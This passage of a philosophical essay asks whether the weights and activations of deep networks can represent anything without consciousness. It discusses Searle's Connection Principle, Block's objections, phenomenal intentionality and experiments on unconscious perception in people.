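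Ned Block, in a commentary on Searle's article, says that cognitive scientists will mainly want to attack this step with the theory that thinking uses a language of inner symbols. On that theory, Ann has one symbol for water and another for H₂O. The first leads her to the tap when she is thirsty, and the second leads her to call a doctor when someone drinks from a bottle labelled "H₂O". The difference in aspectual shape would then be just the difference between the symbols and their effects. A language model might similarly have one pattern of activation for "the morning star" and another for "the evening star". Both names refer to Venus, but the two patterns would lead the model to continue a text differently. Searle would say that this is only as-if intentionality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) reports a reply by Robert Van Gulick, who argues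 that Searle has smuggled consciousness into the notion of aspectual shape, and that the argument fails if the notion is understood more neutrally.

González-Castán objects instead to what the argument implies about people. According to step 4, the sleeper's belief about the Eiffel Tower is nothing but physiology, just like the brain states that regulate the heartbeat, which Searle does not count as mental. The only difference is that the belief can cause a conscious thought. But a seed can cause a tree, and we don't call a seed an unconscious tree. González-Castán compares "unconscious" in "unconscious mental state" with "false" in "false diamond", since a false diamond is not a kind of diamond. Searle comes close to accepting this in a later reply to other critics, where he says that talk of unconscious mental states is talk of the causal powers of the system. If González-Castán is right,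 a sleeping person's beliefs are no more mental, at that moment, than a network's weights, and the only difference is that the person has a capacity for conscious thought that the network lacks.

### What the principle rules out

If the Connection Principle is true and nothing in a network can cause conscious thoughts in that network, then none of the network's states has original intentionality. This applies to both activations and weights, and to both explicit and tacit representations. The words "in that network" are necessary because a language model's states cause conscious thoughts in people who read its output, just as the ink in a book causes them in its readers.

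To reach this result, we have to suppose both that a network is not conscious and that it could not become conscious while remaining the kind of system it is. The first assumption is not enough on its own, since a person in dreamless sleep is not conscious either. How much the second adds depends on what "in principle" means.

The principle also rules out many tacit rules in people. Cognitive scientists often explain a pattern of behaviour, such as grammatical speech, by saying that the speaker represents a rule and that this representation causes the pattern. Searle wants to replace this kind of explanation, as Darwin's followers replaced an older kind in biology. Someone might once have said that a plant turns its leaves towards the sun because it wants light. A biologist now says that a mechanism turns the leaves, and that plants with such a mechanism survived because turning gave them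 more light. Similarly, Searle says, a mechanism in the brain causes the pattern in our speech without any representation of a rule, and the pattern is useful to us.

We can explain a trained network's behaviour in the same two parts. The weights cause the outputs, and gradient descent produced those weights because they lowered the loss. Ramsey reaches a similar conclusion about tacit representation, but he does so because he thinks that ascribing content to the weights explains nothing. Searle's argument implies that the weights have no content at all.

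### Less Conscious and More Conscious People

Block's first objection concerns the words "in principle". To clarify them, Searle had described people who want water but have a blockage that stops this desire from ever becoming conscious. Block calls them the Less Conscious People. Searle wants to count their desire as a mental state. On Block's reading, he can do so because they have the same brain state that we have when we want water, and in us that state can give rise to a conscious desire. In that sense, their desire is accessible in principle.

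Block then applies the same reasoning to a rule of pronunciation. In many dialects of English, speakers pronounce a hard "g" in "finger" but not in "singer". One rule that fits this pattern makes the "ng" soft in words that come from a verb ending in "ng", and hard in other words. If we tell speakers that "to bling" means to look under tables, and ask what to call someone who blings, they say "blinger" with a soft "ng", as in "singer". They have never heard the word before, so they can't be relying on a memorised list. Block concedes that this is only weak evidence that an internal representation of the rule governs their speech. But the strength of the evidence doesn't matter here, because Searle objects to the very idea of such a representation.

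We can also imagine More Conscious People, who are aware of applying this rule when they speak. Whenever they apply it, they are in the same brain state that we are in when we say "singer". If the Less Conscious People's desire is accessible in principle, then by the same reasoning so is our use of the rule, and we merely have a blockage. We could make the same argument about any deep unconscious state, so the principle no longer rules anything out.

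A defender of Searle could answer that the More Conscious People are imaginary, whereas we really do have conscious desires for water. But then whether one person's desire is mental would depend on what happens in other people's heads. If the blockage spread to everyone, the desire for water would stop being mental, even in people who were born with the blockage and in whom nothing had changed.

The example can be extended to networks by imagining a machine whose internal states match those of a current language model, but which is conscious of what those states are about. If sharing a state with a more conscious being is enough to make it accessible in principle, the language model's states are accessible in principle. To exclude them, Searle would have to show that no such machine is possible, and supposing that today's networks are not conscious does not show this.

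### Which sense of "conscious"?

Block's second objection is a dilemma about the word "conscious", which could mean either access consciousness (availability for reasoning and report) or phenomenal consciousness (experience).

Suppose that "consciousness" in the Connection Principle means access consciousness. Two states could then be exactly alike in themselves and differ only in their position, which lets the brain's mechanisms for reasoning and report reach one but not the other. The principle would count only the first as mental, even though the second might still have important effects on what the person thinks and does. Block asks who would care about such a conception of the mental. There would also be no reason to think that aspectual shape depends on this kind of consciousness, since a thought could keep its aspectual shape whether or not the person could report it.

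Oddly, on this reading, some of a language model's contents would count as mental even if the model has no experience, because it can use them in reasoning and report them. Know-how in its weights that it can't report would not count.

So Searle presumably means phenomenal consciousness. Block asks how Searle would then know that deep unconscious states lack it. Someone who arrives at the office with no memory of the drive may still have experienced the red lights on the way. Cognitive scientists often think of the mind as a collection of modules with limited access to one another. A state of one module could be phenomenally conscious even if the modules responsible for speech had no information about it. Block puts the burden of proof on Searle, who wants to reform cognitive science on the ground that its rules and representations involve no experience.

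Block adds that even if exactly the same states turned out to be conscious in both senses, we would not know which sense was more basic. A thought might be available for report because there is something it is like to have it, or there might be something it is like to have it only because it is available for report. In the second case, the thought could have had its aspectual shape before it was conscious in either sense.

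In his response to the commentators, Searle says that he uses "consciousness" in only one sense, for the awareness that begins when we wake and lasts until we fall into dreamless sleep or a coma. It also includes dreams. It can be more or less intense, but a system either has some or has none. He denies relying on introspection, and says that his claims are about what mental states are, not how we know about them. Searle thinks that Block confuses inattention with unconsciousness in the case of the driver. The driver is conscious of the road at the edge of attention, much as we are conscious of the feel of a shirt on our skin, and a driver who was totally unconscious of the road would crash.

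This response answers the example of the driver, but not for the reason Searle gives. Driverless cars stop at red lights, and if their networks are not conscious, avoiding a crash does not require consciousness. The response also makes Block's question harder to dismiss, because if it is right, people can have experiences they hardly notice. We can set that question aside for deep networks, since we are supposing that they have no experience. Block's other question still matters, because if a thought can have its aspectual shape before it is conscious, a network's lack of consciousness does not show that its states lack aspectual shape.

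According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore make the related complaint that no account of what it takes for a mental state to be potentially conscious makes the Connection Principle both plausible and a threat to cognitive science.

### Can functions replace consciousness?

Gillett (1996), in *Searle and the "Deep Unconscious"*, defends a notion of the unconscious broad enough to include mental processes that could never become conscious. Gillett replies to Searle mainly with Ruth Millikan's theory of functions, which defines intentionality without mentioning consciousness. If a state's history and use can give it content, as Millikan holds, then step 3 of Searle's argument looks false.

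But Searle could point out that functions don't distinguish well between water and H₂O. Natural selection favoured animals that drank water, and the same animals drank H₂O. If Ann's desire presents its object as water, selection history alone won't explain why. The explanation would have to include how the rest of her mind uses the state, such as its links to thoughts about taps rather than chemistry. Gillett could also reply that deep unconscious states have coarser contents than Ann's desire. A state in early vision might represent an edge without any further question about how it presents the edge.

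Training can give a network's states functions too, so this reply would allow a network to have original intentionality without consciousness. That intentionality might still not be mental. The unconscious processes that Gillett defends belong to people who also have conscious thoughts, and a plant's internal clock has a function but does not belong to a mind.

### Phenomenal intentionality

Searle's principle is one version of a wider view, the phenomenal intentionality theory. A phenomenal intentional state is a state whose aboutness consists in what it is like to be in it. Someone who has the experience of seeing a red cube, for instance, would represent a red cube just by having that experience, whatever had caused it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three theses:

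| Form | What it says about intentional states | Some defenders | If a network has no conscious states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | All of them are phenomenal intentional states | David Pitt, Katalin Farkas, Angela Mendelovici | None of its states is about anything |
| Moderate | All of them either are phenomenal intentional states or get their intentionality at least partly from such states | John Searle, Brian Loar, Terence Horgan and John Tienson, Uriah Kriegel | Its states can be about something only with the help of conscious states elsewhere |
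| Weak | Some of them are phenomenal intentional states | Charles Siewert, David Chalmers and many others | The question stays open |

Few philosophers hold the strong form, because people have beliefs even when they are not thinking about them. Someone who believes that grass is green may go days without any experience to do with grass. Pitt and Mendelovici deny that such a standing belief is an intentional state. They think it is, roughly, a disposition to have one. On this view, neither the knowledge stored in a human brain's connections nor the knowledge stored in a network's weights is about anything until it produces a conscious thought, which the network never does.

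Defenders of the moderate form disagree about how a state can get its intentionality from conscious states. Searle holds that the state must be a disposition to have conscious states. Loar, Horgan and Tienson hold that it must stand in the right functional relations to them, so that a belief about grass is about grass because of its connections to a web of conscious thoughts and perceptions. A person's tacit knowledge of grammar might have such connections, but the weights of a non-conscious network cannot, because the network has no conscious thoughts or perceptions. David Bourget argues that the parts of the brain responsible for unconscious processing do not seem to represent anything when we imagine them outside the organism. A deep network resembles a piece of visual cortex that was never in an organism.

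The moderate form, however, does not require the conscious states to belong to the same system. The encyclopedia compares how unconscious states get their contents with how words, on many views, get their meanings from speakers' intentions. A language model's states might similarly get some of their content from the experiences of the people who wrote its training text. That would satisfy the moderate form, but the content would be derived.

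All three theses are about actual intentional states, not all possible ones, so a defender can allow that some merely possible creature has intentionality that owes nothing to consciousness. Deep networks are actual, so the strong and moderate forms cover them. But if someone presents a network as a case of intentionality without consciousness, a defender can't simply cite the claim that there are no such cases, because a real one would refute it. The defender needs a reason to think that only consciousness could give a state content, and such a reason would normally apply to possible states as well.

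### Does only consciousness make content definite?

Many arguments for phenomenal intentionality support only the claim that consciousness is sufficient for some intentionality. For example, it is hard to conceive of someone who experiences red without representing red. Sufficiency is enough for the weak form of the view, which leaves open whether networks without consciousness have mental representations. To show that they don't, an argument has to establish that consciousness is necessary for mental representation.

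Horgan, Tienson, Pitt and others argue that mental content cannot be definite without consciousness. When people think about rabbits, they are not thinking about undetached parts of rabbits. But there are undetached rabbit parts wherever there are rabbits, so a Martian who knew every physical fact about the Earth could not tell which of these people were thinking about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a mathematical example from Saul Kripke, who invented an operation called "quus" that gives the same results as "plus" when both numbers are less than 57, and 5 in all other cases. So 57 quus 2 is 5. The problem is to say what makes it true that someone means "plus" and not "quus".

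We could test whether a system adds by asking for the sum of 57 and 2, but for any limited system we can invent an operation that differs from addition only beyond the system's limits. We say that an eight-digit pocket calculator adds, and that it runs out of room when a sum passes 99,999,999. Its circuits would be the same if we said that it computes an operation that departs from addition after that point. According to the argument, the physical facts about a person also leave open which operation the person means by "plus", yet the person does mean addition, and only the conscious experience of understanding "plus" can explain this. If so, there would be no fact about which operation a network without experience represents, just as nothing in a classifier's training settled whether its state S was about wolves or snow.

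The argument works only if thinking of addition is a different experience from thinking of the invented operation. It is controversial whether thoughts come with distinctive experiences of this sort. Even if they do, it is hard to see how an experience could make a thought about one operation rather than the other when the two differ only for numbers too large for anyone to think about. If experience can't do this, people's thoughts are indefinite too, and the argument doesn't distinguish people from networks.

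The argument also implies that consciousness is something over and above the physical facts, since its premises are that content is definite, that the physical facts do not make it definite, and that consciousness does. Many philosophers will not accept this implication, and anyone who thinks the mind is entirely physical has a reason to reject one of the premises.

Krzanowski (2025), in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, argues that even a conscious language model might not mean anything by its words. Someone can consciously and deliberately copy hieroglyphs without thereby grasping any content that could be right or wrong. This is a good reason to doubt that consciousness is sufficient for meaning, but it could still be necessary. A defender of phenomenal intentionality can add that the copyist's experience is still about something, namely the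 shapes on the page.

### An ideal interpreter

Kriegel's version of the moderate form is the most favourable to networks. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, an unconscious state has a given content if and only if an ideal interpreter would be disposed to ascribe that content to it. The interpreter is perfectly rational and knows every fact about the world except the facts about derived content, which the interpretation is supposed to determine. The interpreter need not exist. Unconscious content is derived from the conscious states that such an interpreter would have.

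Kriegel means this definition to cover unconscious states in people, including those that could never become conscious, but nothing in it limits it to people. The ideal interpreter would know a classifier's weights, its training photographs, and what the person who labelled them was consciously thinking. The interpreter might therefore say that S was about wolves if the labeller had been sorting by animal, and about snow if by snow. The interpreter could also ascribe tacit content to the weights, if that was the most rational way to make sense of the network.

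It isn't clear how much the interpreter's consciousness contributes. A perfectly rational interpreter would need good reasons for ascribing one content rather than another, and those reasons would be facts about the network and its history. We might then say that these facts give the state its content and the interpreter merely recognises it. If instead the ascription creates the content, the content is derived, and a network's states are about something only in the way words in a book are. Kriegel accepts this for unconscious states in people as well. On this theory, a network's tacit representations could be of the same kind as ours, but both would depend on an interpreter who doesn't have to exist.

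### Experience as explicit representation

The phenomenal intentionality theory uses consciousness to explain representation. O'Brien and Opie (1999) reverse this order of explanation in *A connectionist theory of phenomenal experience*. They propose that experience consists of explicit representation in the brain's networks, so whatever the brain represents only tacitly is unconscious.

According to most theories in cognitive science, a representation becomes conscious because of what happens to it. On Bernard Baars's global workspace theory, for example, many specialised processes work unconsciously, and a content becomes conscious when one of them broadcasts it to the rest of the brain. O'Brien and Opie call this kind of theory a process theory. They propose a vehicle theory, on which a representation is conscious because of the kind of physical state it is.

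They think the classical picture of the mind as a symbol-manipulating computer cannot support a vehicle theory. When people make a decision, they draw on many beliefs that they are not conscious of at the time. In a classical computer, a stored belief can affect the others only if the machine has an explicit symbol for it. The mind would then need countless explicit symbols working unconsciously, so being explicit could not be what makes a representation conscious.

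In a network, knowledge can have effects without ever becoming explicit. The weights determine which patterns of activation the network can produce, so they store those patterns in what O'Brien and Opie call potentially explicit form. The same weights also do the processing, so they carry the network's tacit know-how. A classical computer keeps its potentially explicit and tacit knowledge separate, but in a network both depend on the same connections, and the network uses all of its stored knowledge whenever it responds to an input. The weights can therefore account for the mind's unconscious work. O'Brien and Opie identify explicit representations, which are stable patterns of activation, with experiences. When someone sees a familiar face in a crowd, one pattern would be the experience of the face and another the feeling of familiarity, but the person would never experience the connections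 that produced them.

O'Brien and Opie call a pattern stable when the neurons in a network are all firing at constant rates, which they may do for only some tens of milliseconds. They say that until the neurons reach constant rates, there is no definite pattern that could have a content. The brain contains many networks, so on their view people would have many separate experiences at once and would be conscious of far more than theorists usually suppose.

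The main objection is that the brain seems to contain stable patterns that nobody experiences. Psychologists have long taken experiments on unconscious perception as evidence of this, although O'Brien and Opie argue that the experiments were badly controlled. Mangan, in *What's new here?*, objects on theoretical grounds. A network gives the most information once it has settled. If settling always produced an experience, the networks that do the brain's unconscious work could never settle and would lack this advantage. Mangan finds no evidence from neurons or behaviour that these networks lack it, and says that almost all existing models of neural networks assume the opposite.

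O'Brien and Opie answer that work on consciousness in neural networks is too young for their view to violate any consensus. That is fair, but it doesn't explain how unsettled networks could do the necessary processing. Their own account makes this harder to explain, because they hold that one network can complete its processing only if it gets stable input from another. There should then be an experience wherever one network in the brain passes a finished result to the next, including in the earliest stages of vision, where most people would say they experience nothing.

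### A simulated hurricane

On O'Brien and Opie's theory, a deep network running on an ordinary computer would have no experiences, because the computer only simulates the network. It stores a list of numbers that describe how active each unit is, and an algorithm updates them. In a brain, the active elements are physically connected and continuously affect one another. O'Brien and Opie say that a simulated stable pattern is no more a stable pattern than a simulated hurricane is a hurricane. They accept that an artificial network with the right physical structure would have some experiences, but they don't say whether anyone could build one from electronic chips.

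This agrees with the supposition that today's networks are not conscious, but it leaves unclear whether they have real representations. If a simulated pattern of activation is not a real one, perhaps it is not a real representation either. The same doubt would apply to the weights, since they too are numbers that describe connections. Dretske holds that a tacit belief must connect states that already represent something, so on his view a network with no explicit representations would have no tacit beliefs.

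However, O'Brien and Opie's favourite example counts against this strict reading. NETtalk, a network from the 1980s, learned to turn written English into speech sounds. They say that its patterns of activation represent the relations between letters and sounds, because differences among the patterns match differences among those relations. But NETtalk was simulated on a digital computer, so if its patterns are representations, a simulated network can have representations without experience. Their hypothesis is consistent with this, because it identifies experience with explicit representation only in networks made of neurons, or of something with the same physical structure.

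O'Brien and Opie have to hold that simulating experience doesn't produce it, just as a simulated hurricane doesn't make anything wet. But NETtalk suggests that a simulated network can have real representations, just as a simulated calculator gives real sums. If so, a deep network could have both explicit and tacit representations without being conscious. Being unconscious would not by itself stop the tacit ones from being mental, since O'Brien and Opie treat the knowledge stored in the brain's connections as part of the mind, though nobody experiences it.

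### "Not mental" and "not a representation"

Block remarks that few cognitive scientists care whether the states they postulate are *mental*, as long as they are representations. A linguist who explains how people pronounce "singer" by saying that they internally represent a rule needs that representation to have content. The explanation would be just as good if we reserved the word "mental" for something else. But Block also sees that Searle's argument bears on whether such states have content, not only on whether to call them mental. If only consciousness can give a state an aspectual shape, and every state with original intentionality has one, then a state that could never be conscious has no original content.

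The argument is more persuasive against the claim that networks have mental states than against the claim that they have representations. Ann's desire presents the water in a particular way, and an account of her mind that left this out would be incomplete. It is less obvious that every representation must present its object in such a specific way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Martin Davies suggests that Searle may be right about one kind of intentionality, but that cognitive science also uses other kinds that do not depend on consciousness. Someone who accepts this can say that a network has representations, even tacit ones, without having mental states.

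Another option is to give up representation and keep computation. Some commentators on Searle's article agreed that there is no deep unconscious intentionality, but thought that programs could explain what the brain does without it. Searle has separate doubts about whether the brain is a computer, but he allows that the Connection Principle does not settle this. He says he can explain what his own computer does by the fact that it is running one text editor and not another. Similarly, researchers could still explain a network's outputs by its weights and activations, even if none of them were about anything.

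Mendelovici, Horgan, Tienson and George Graham stress that both sides accept that unconscious states have causes and effects, that they vary with things in the world, and that it can be useful to treat them as if they represented those things. The two sides disagree about whether the states really do represent them, which affects whether a state can be wrong. If S is a representation of wolves, but not a mental one, then S is wrong when the classifier is given an image of a husky on snow. But if S is not a representation, it can't be wrong about anything, and the only mistake is in the word "wolf" as people read it.

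## Unconscious representation in people, and systems with no person

If people can represent things without experiencing them, a state does not have to be conscious to be about something. Psychologists have looked for unconscious representations in patients with brain damage, in healthy people who are shown a picture too briefly to notice it, and in people who learn rules they cannot state.

### Guessing in a blind field

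In the early 1970s, surgeons removed part of a patient's primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. Afterwards the patient, known as D.B., said he saw nothing in most of the left half of his visual field. In 1974, Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues reported that when they asked him to guess, he could point towards a light in the blind area and tell a vertical line from a horizontal one far more accurately than he would have by chance. He was surprised to learn how well he had done. Weiskrantz called this ability blindsight. Another patient, T.N., lost the primary visual cortex on both sides of the brain to two strokes. In 2008, Beatrice de Gelder and colleagues had him walk down a corridor full of obstacles, and he avoided them although he said he could see nothing.

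It is natural to say that D.B. represented the light, because some state of his brain varied with the light's position, guided his hand, and was wrong when he pointed to the wrong place.

In 2007, Navindra Persaud and colleagues asked a third patient, G.Y., to bet money on his guesses. In his blind area, he guessed correctly about 70% of the time, but he placed the higher bet on only about half of his correct guesses. He could have won more if he had known when he was likely to be right.

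### Blind or cautious?

The philosopher Ian Phillips doubts that these patients lack visual experience. They may have conscious vision so faint and strange that they hesitate to call it seeing. G.Y., for example, sometimes reported an impression of movement in his blind area, particularly when something moved fast. Cautious people will say no when an experimenter asks whether they saw anything, but they will use whatever faint experience they have when they must guess.

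A person who is cautious about saying "I saw it" can deny seeing most lights and still guess well when they appeared. Suppose that each trial gives the person some amount of visual evidence, which varies randomly around 0 when the screen is blank and around 1 when there is a light, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. If the person says "I saw it" only when the evidence is above 2, they report 16% of the lights, deny seeing the other 84%, and report a light on 2% of the blank trials. Now suppose that the light appears in one of two time periods and the person has to guess which. Picking the period with more evidence gives the right answer 76% of the time. The same evidence lies behind both the denials and the correct guesses, and all of it might be conscious.

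Psychologists can correct for caution by calculating a person's sensitivity, d′, which is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. If z converts a proportion into standard deviations, then:

- d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms), when the person answers yes or no
- d′ = √2 × z(correct answers), when the person chooses between two periods

For our cautious person, d′ is −1 − (−2) = 1 on the yes-or-no test and √2 × 0.71, also 1, on the forced choice, so caution changes the answers but not d′. Paul Azzopardi and Alan Cowey used this measure in 1997 to reply to the sceptics. They gave G.Y. both kinds of test with the same stimuli and found that his sensitivity was higher on the forced choice. People with normal sight showed no such difference when looking at stimuli they could barely see.

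A sceptic can answer that the calculation assumes a steady threshold. If G.Y.'s threshold for saying yes drifted from trial to trial, his sensitivity on the yes-or-no task would look too low, while his forced-choice sensitivity would be unaffected. The betting experiment has a similar weakness, since someone who hates losing money may bet low despite having some idea of the answer. Blindsight is probably more than ordinary faint vision combined with caution, but the evidence comes from a handful of patients and does not rule out an unusual kind of experience.

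### Hidden primes

A prime is a stimulus that affects how someone responds to a later one, called the target. In masked priming, the experimenter shows the prime for a few hundredths of a second and then covers it with a meaningless pattern, so that people say they saw only the target. In a 1998 experiment by Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues, people pressed one button if the target number was greater than 5 and another if it was smaller. A masked prime, also a number, appeared for 43 milliseconds before each target. People responded about 24 milliseconds faster when both numbers were greater than 5 or both were smaller.

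The brain seems to have represented the hidden number as large or small. But the experiment used the same few numbers as primes and as targets, so people might only have learned to connect the look of each number with a button. In 2001, Lionel Naccache and Dehaene found the effect even for numbers that had appeared only as primes, which people couldn't have learned to connect with a button. Hidden primes also affect people in ways that their task doesn't call for. *Unconscious Processing of Unattended Features in Human Visual Cortex* reports an experiment in which people attended to a target's shape and ignored its colour. They responded faster only if the hidden prime was identical to the target, which suggests that their brains had registered the prime's colour as well as its shape.

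In *A theory of implicit and explicit knowledge*, Dienes and Perner (1998) suggest why people can't report a prime they didn't notice. If the word "butter" flashes by unnoticed, people are more likely to say "butter" when asked to name a milk product, but they don't answer "butter" when asked which word just appeared. On this account, the brain represents the property of being the word "butter" without representing that any event had this property. The word is therefore ready as an answer, but the person has no past event to connect it with.

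Masked priming experiments need to show that people did not see the prime, but experimenters often use too few trials to establish this. Suppose someone sees just enough to answer correctly 60% of the time. In a test of 20 trials, they would need at least 15 correct answers to score clearly better than chance, and they would manage this only about one time in eight. The rest of the time, the experimenter would wrongly conclude that they saw nothing. Mei and Soto (2025) mention this criticism in *Brain Representation in Conscious and Unconscious Vision* and add that effects of unconscious information on behaviour have been hard to replicate.

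### A grammar nobody can state

Artificial grammar learning is closer to tacit know-how than the brief state produced by a hidden prime. In 1967, Arthur Reber asked people to memorise strings of letters without telling them that a set of rules had generated the strings. He then told them that there were rules and asked them to judge whether new strings followed the rules. They were right nearly 80% of the time, although they could say little about the rules. In later experiments, people have more often scored between 60% and 70%. As Dienes and Perner report, Reber defined implicit learning as learning that happens largely without conscious attempts to learn and largely without explicit knowledge of what one has learned.

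It is less clear that people learn the *rules*. Consider a tiny grammar that allows only the strings TPXT and VPXV, with any number of extra P's, so every string ends with the letter it begins with. One person might learn this rule, while another might learn only which pairs of letters occur next to each other (TP, PP, PX, XT, VP and XV). Both would accept TPPXT and reject TXPT. They would disagree about TPXV, which breaks the rule but contains only familiar pairs.

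In 1990, Pierre Perruchet and Chantal Pacteau found that people who had studied only pairs of letters judged new strings almost as well as people who had studied whole strings. But people can also apply what they have learned, though less accurately, to strings made of different letters, where familiar pairs don't help. Amnesic patients judge new strings about as well as healthy people, even though they are worse at recognising the strings they studied, so conscious memories of those strings can't explain the whole ability.

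Someone who has learned six pairs of letters has six separable pieces of knowledge, but Davies requires a single state for tacit knowledge of a rule. These experiments therefore support the claim that people have know-how they can't state more strongly than the claim that this know-how takes the form of a rule. They are also weak evidence about know-how without consciousness in general, because the participants consciously saw every letter and often had a conscious feeling that a string looked right.

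### Decoding pictures that nobody saw

Mei, Santana and Soto (2022), in *Informative neural representations of unseen contents during higher-order processing in human brains*, looked for representations of unseen pictures in the brain and then simulated the result in deep networks. Seven people each completed 1,728 trials in a scanner over six days. They were shown 96 greyscale pictures, half of animate things such as animals and half of inanimate things such as vehicles. On each trial, a picture appeared briefly between two bursts of visual noise, each lasting a fifth of a second. The person then judged whether it showed something animate and reported having seen it clearly, glimpsed it briefly or not seen it at all.

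A program kept adjusting how long the pictures stayed on the screen, so that people would often see nothing. The pictures lasted 25 milliseconds on average when people reported no experience, and 47 milliseconds when they reported a clear one. When they reported no experience, three of the seven people still judged better than chance, like patients with blindsight, but the other four did not. Phillips's objection doesn't apply to these four in the usual way, because a faint experience that they were too cautious to report should have improved their guesses.

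The scanner measures changes in blood oxygen at many points in the brain, which indicate where neurons are active. The researchers trained simple classifiers to tell from the pattern of activity whether a picture showed something animate, much like training a probe on a network's activations. The classifiers worked on unseen pictures when they used activity from areas that recognize objects, and also from parietal and frontal areas, which are further along in visual processing. Classifiers trained on seen pictures worked on unseen ones too, so Mei and colleagues concluded that the brain represents both in overlapping ways.

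In their later analysis of the same data, Mei and Soto trained each classifier on one person's brain and tested it on another's, which gave 42 pairs of people. They measured success by the chance that the classifier would rank a random animate trial above a random inanimate one, so guessing gives 0.5. Success was significantly but only slightly above 0.5 in many areas. The scale on their maps ends at 0.55, though single points could exceed it. When they kept only the four people whose guesses were at chance, the classifiers still worked in visual and parietal areas but no longer in prefrontal ones, possibly because four people give only 12 pairs. They treated the 42 pairs as independent, but each person belongs to 12 of them, so the results are less certain than they would be with 42 independent pairs.

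Mei and Soto also used a deep network, ResNet50, to test whether the brain groups unseen pictures as a network does. They predicted each person's brain activity from the network's activations, using a model fitted to someone else. They then checked whether pictures with similar predicted patterns produced similar actual patterns. The match was significant for both seen and unseen pictures, even in the four people whose guesses were no better than chance, but it was very weak, with correlations of a few hundredths.

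Other researchers agree that unseen stimuli leave traces in the brain. According to *An Information-Based Approach to Consciousness*, masking studies have found information in the primary visual cortex about stimuli that people could not consciously identify. But *No Evidence for Neural Overlap between Unconsciously Processed and Imagined Stimuli* disputes that these traces overlap with those of seen or imagined stimuli. In an object-recognition area on the left side of the brain, classifiers were right 51.2% of the time for unseen stimuli, 51.9% for seen ones and 52.8% for imagined ones. Training the classifiers on seen or imagined stimuli did not help them identify unseen ones in any area. The unseen stimuli may have produced different kinds of patterns, or the signals may have been too weak to reveal any overlap.

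The four people whose guesses were at chance don't provide a clear case of unconscious representation. Their guesses suggest that they didn't experience the pictures, but also that the information in their brains didn't help them guess. If a state must affect what the system does to count as a representation, as Baker and colleagues require at their third level, decoding doesn't show that these people represented the pictures. Mei and Soto acknowledge this requirement, and say that unconscious contents may affect behaviour under conditions that researchers have yet to identify. In *Unconscious Manipulation of Conceptual Representations with Decoded Neurofeedback Impacts Search Behavior*, Margolles, Elosegi and colleagues (2024) avoided weak stimuli. They gave people feedback on their own brain activity that led them to produce a particular pattern without knowing what it stood for, and this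 affected how they later searched for things. This is better evidence that the information was used, but Phillips can again ask whether the participants were faintly aware of it.

### Networks that fail and still carry the answer

For the simulation, Mei and colleagues gave deep networks a similar task with noisy pictures. *Assessing the representation of seen and unseen contents in human brains*, a thesis on the same experiments, reports that with enough noise, the networks could no longer classify the pictures. But a separate classifier trained on the activations of a hidden layer could still identify which kind of picture the network had received.

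It may seem odd that a network could contain the answer and fail to give it. A toy network with two hidden units shows one way this could happen. Let s be 1 for an animate picture and 0 for an inanimate one, and let n be the effect of noise:

- h1 = s + n
- h2 = n

In clear pictures, n is 0, so a network that trains on them can answer "animate" whenever h1 is above 0.5 and always be right. In very noisy pictures, n can be anything between −100 and 100, so h1 depends almost entirely on the noise, and the network is right about half the time. But h1 − h2 still equals s, so a classifier that learns to subtract h2 from h1 will never make a mistake. The network fails on noisy pictures because nothing in its training required it to subtract.

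So a system that performs at chance can still contain information, even if it isn't conscious and has nothing peculiar to brains. This removes one reason for finding the results in people mysterious, but it doesn't make the network's hidden states unconscious in the way that a person's are. Going from 25 to 47 milliseconds changes what people experience as well as how well they judge the picture, whereas giving a clearer picture to a network that has no experience changes only its performance. The simulation therefore models people's failure at the task but not their failure to see the picture.

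The toy network doesn't use the difference between h1 and h2 either; only the researchers' classifier does. With clear pictures, the network's output does depend on h1, so h1 is a much better candidate for a representation than anything a classifier finds in the noisy case. Because the scanner and the classifier both read temporary activity, neither result is about tacit representation, which would have to be in the connections.

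### Every subject is a person

All the participants in these experiments were conscious. Someone with blindsight is awake, sees normally in other parts of the visual field, and has thoughts about the experiment. So the results show at most that a state of a conscious person can represent something without itself being conscious. They don't show that a state could represent anything in a system with no consciousness.

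Searle could accept most of these results. A picture that someone misses at 25 milliseconds becomes visible if it stays on the screen a little longer, and if Mei and colleagues are right about the overlap, the brain states in the two cases are alike. The unseen state would then be the kind of state that can become conscious, as the Connection Principle requires. Those who think unconscious states get their content from links to conscious ones can say something similar about blindsight. Grammar learning is harder for Searle to explain, because people may never become aware of the rules, but a defender could reply that they learned only dispositions to have conscious feelings about strings.

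We could rule out these replies only by studying a normally working human visual system in someone who had never been conscious, and no experiment can do that. Whether the results carry over to deep networks therefore depends on an argument about what a person contributes.

### Dennett's distinction and its readings

Dennett introduced the terms in his 1969 book *Content and Consciousness*, where he contrasted the personal level of explanation, which concerns people and their sensations and activities, with the "sub-personal" level of brains and events in the nervous system. Rupert, in *The Self in the Age of Cognitive Science*, gives the example of Sarah, who goes to the kitchen because she wants a sandwich and believes she can make one there. This explanation is personal because it mentions her desire and belief. An account of how her retina responds to light and how her brain uses those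 responses to find the edges of the kitchen table would be subpersonal.

Drayson (2012), in *The uses and abuses of the personal/subpersonal distinction*, argues that Dennett distinguished two kinds of explanation, not two kinds of state. Personal explanations cite earlier events, as when we say that a window broke because someone threw a stone. Subpersonal explanations cite parts, as when we explain how the glass shatters by describing its molecular structure. In psychology, a subpersonal explanation divides an ability into simpler abilities, and those into simpler ones still, until a plain mechanism can perform them. This avoids explaining intelligence by positing an equally intelligent being inside the head.

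Personal and subpersonal explanations can refer to the same state. If a belief is a computational state of the brain, as Jerry Fodor held, personal explanations describe it as a belief and subpersonal ones describe it as a computational state. Drayson thinks that people who speak of "subpersonal states" usually mean what Stephen Stich called subdoxastic states. These carry information that a person can't become aware of or use in reasoning or speech, such as a stored rule of grammar. Personal explanations can also include unconscious states, such as Freud's unconscious desires, so the personal/subpersonal distinction differs from the conscious/unconscious one.

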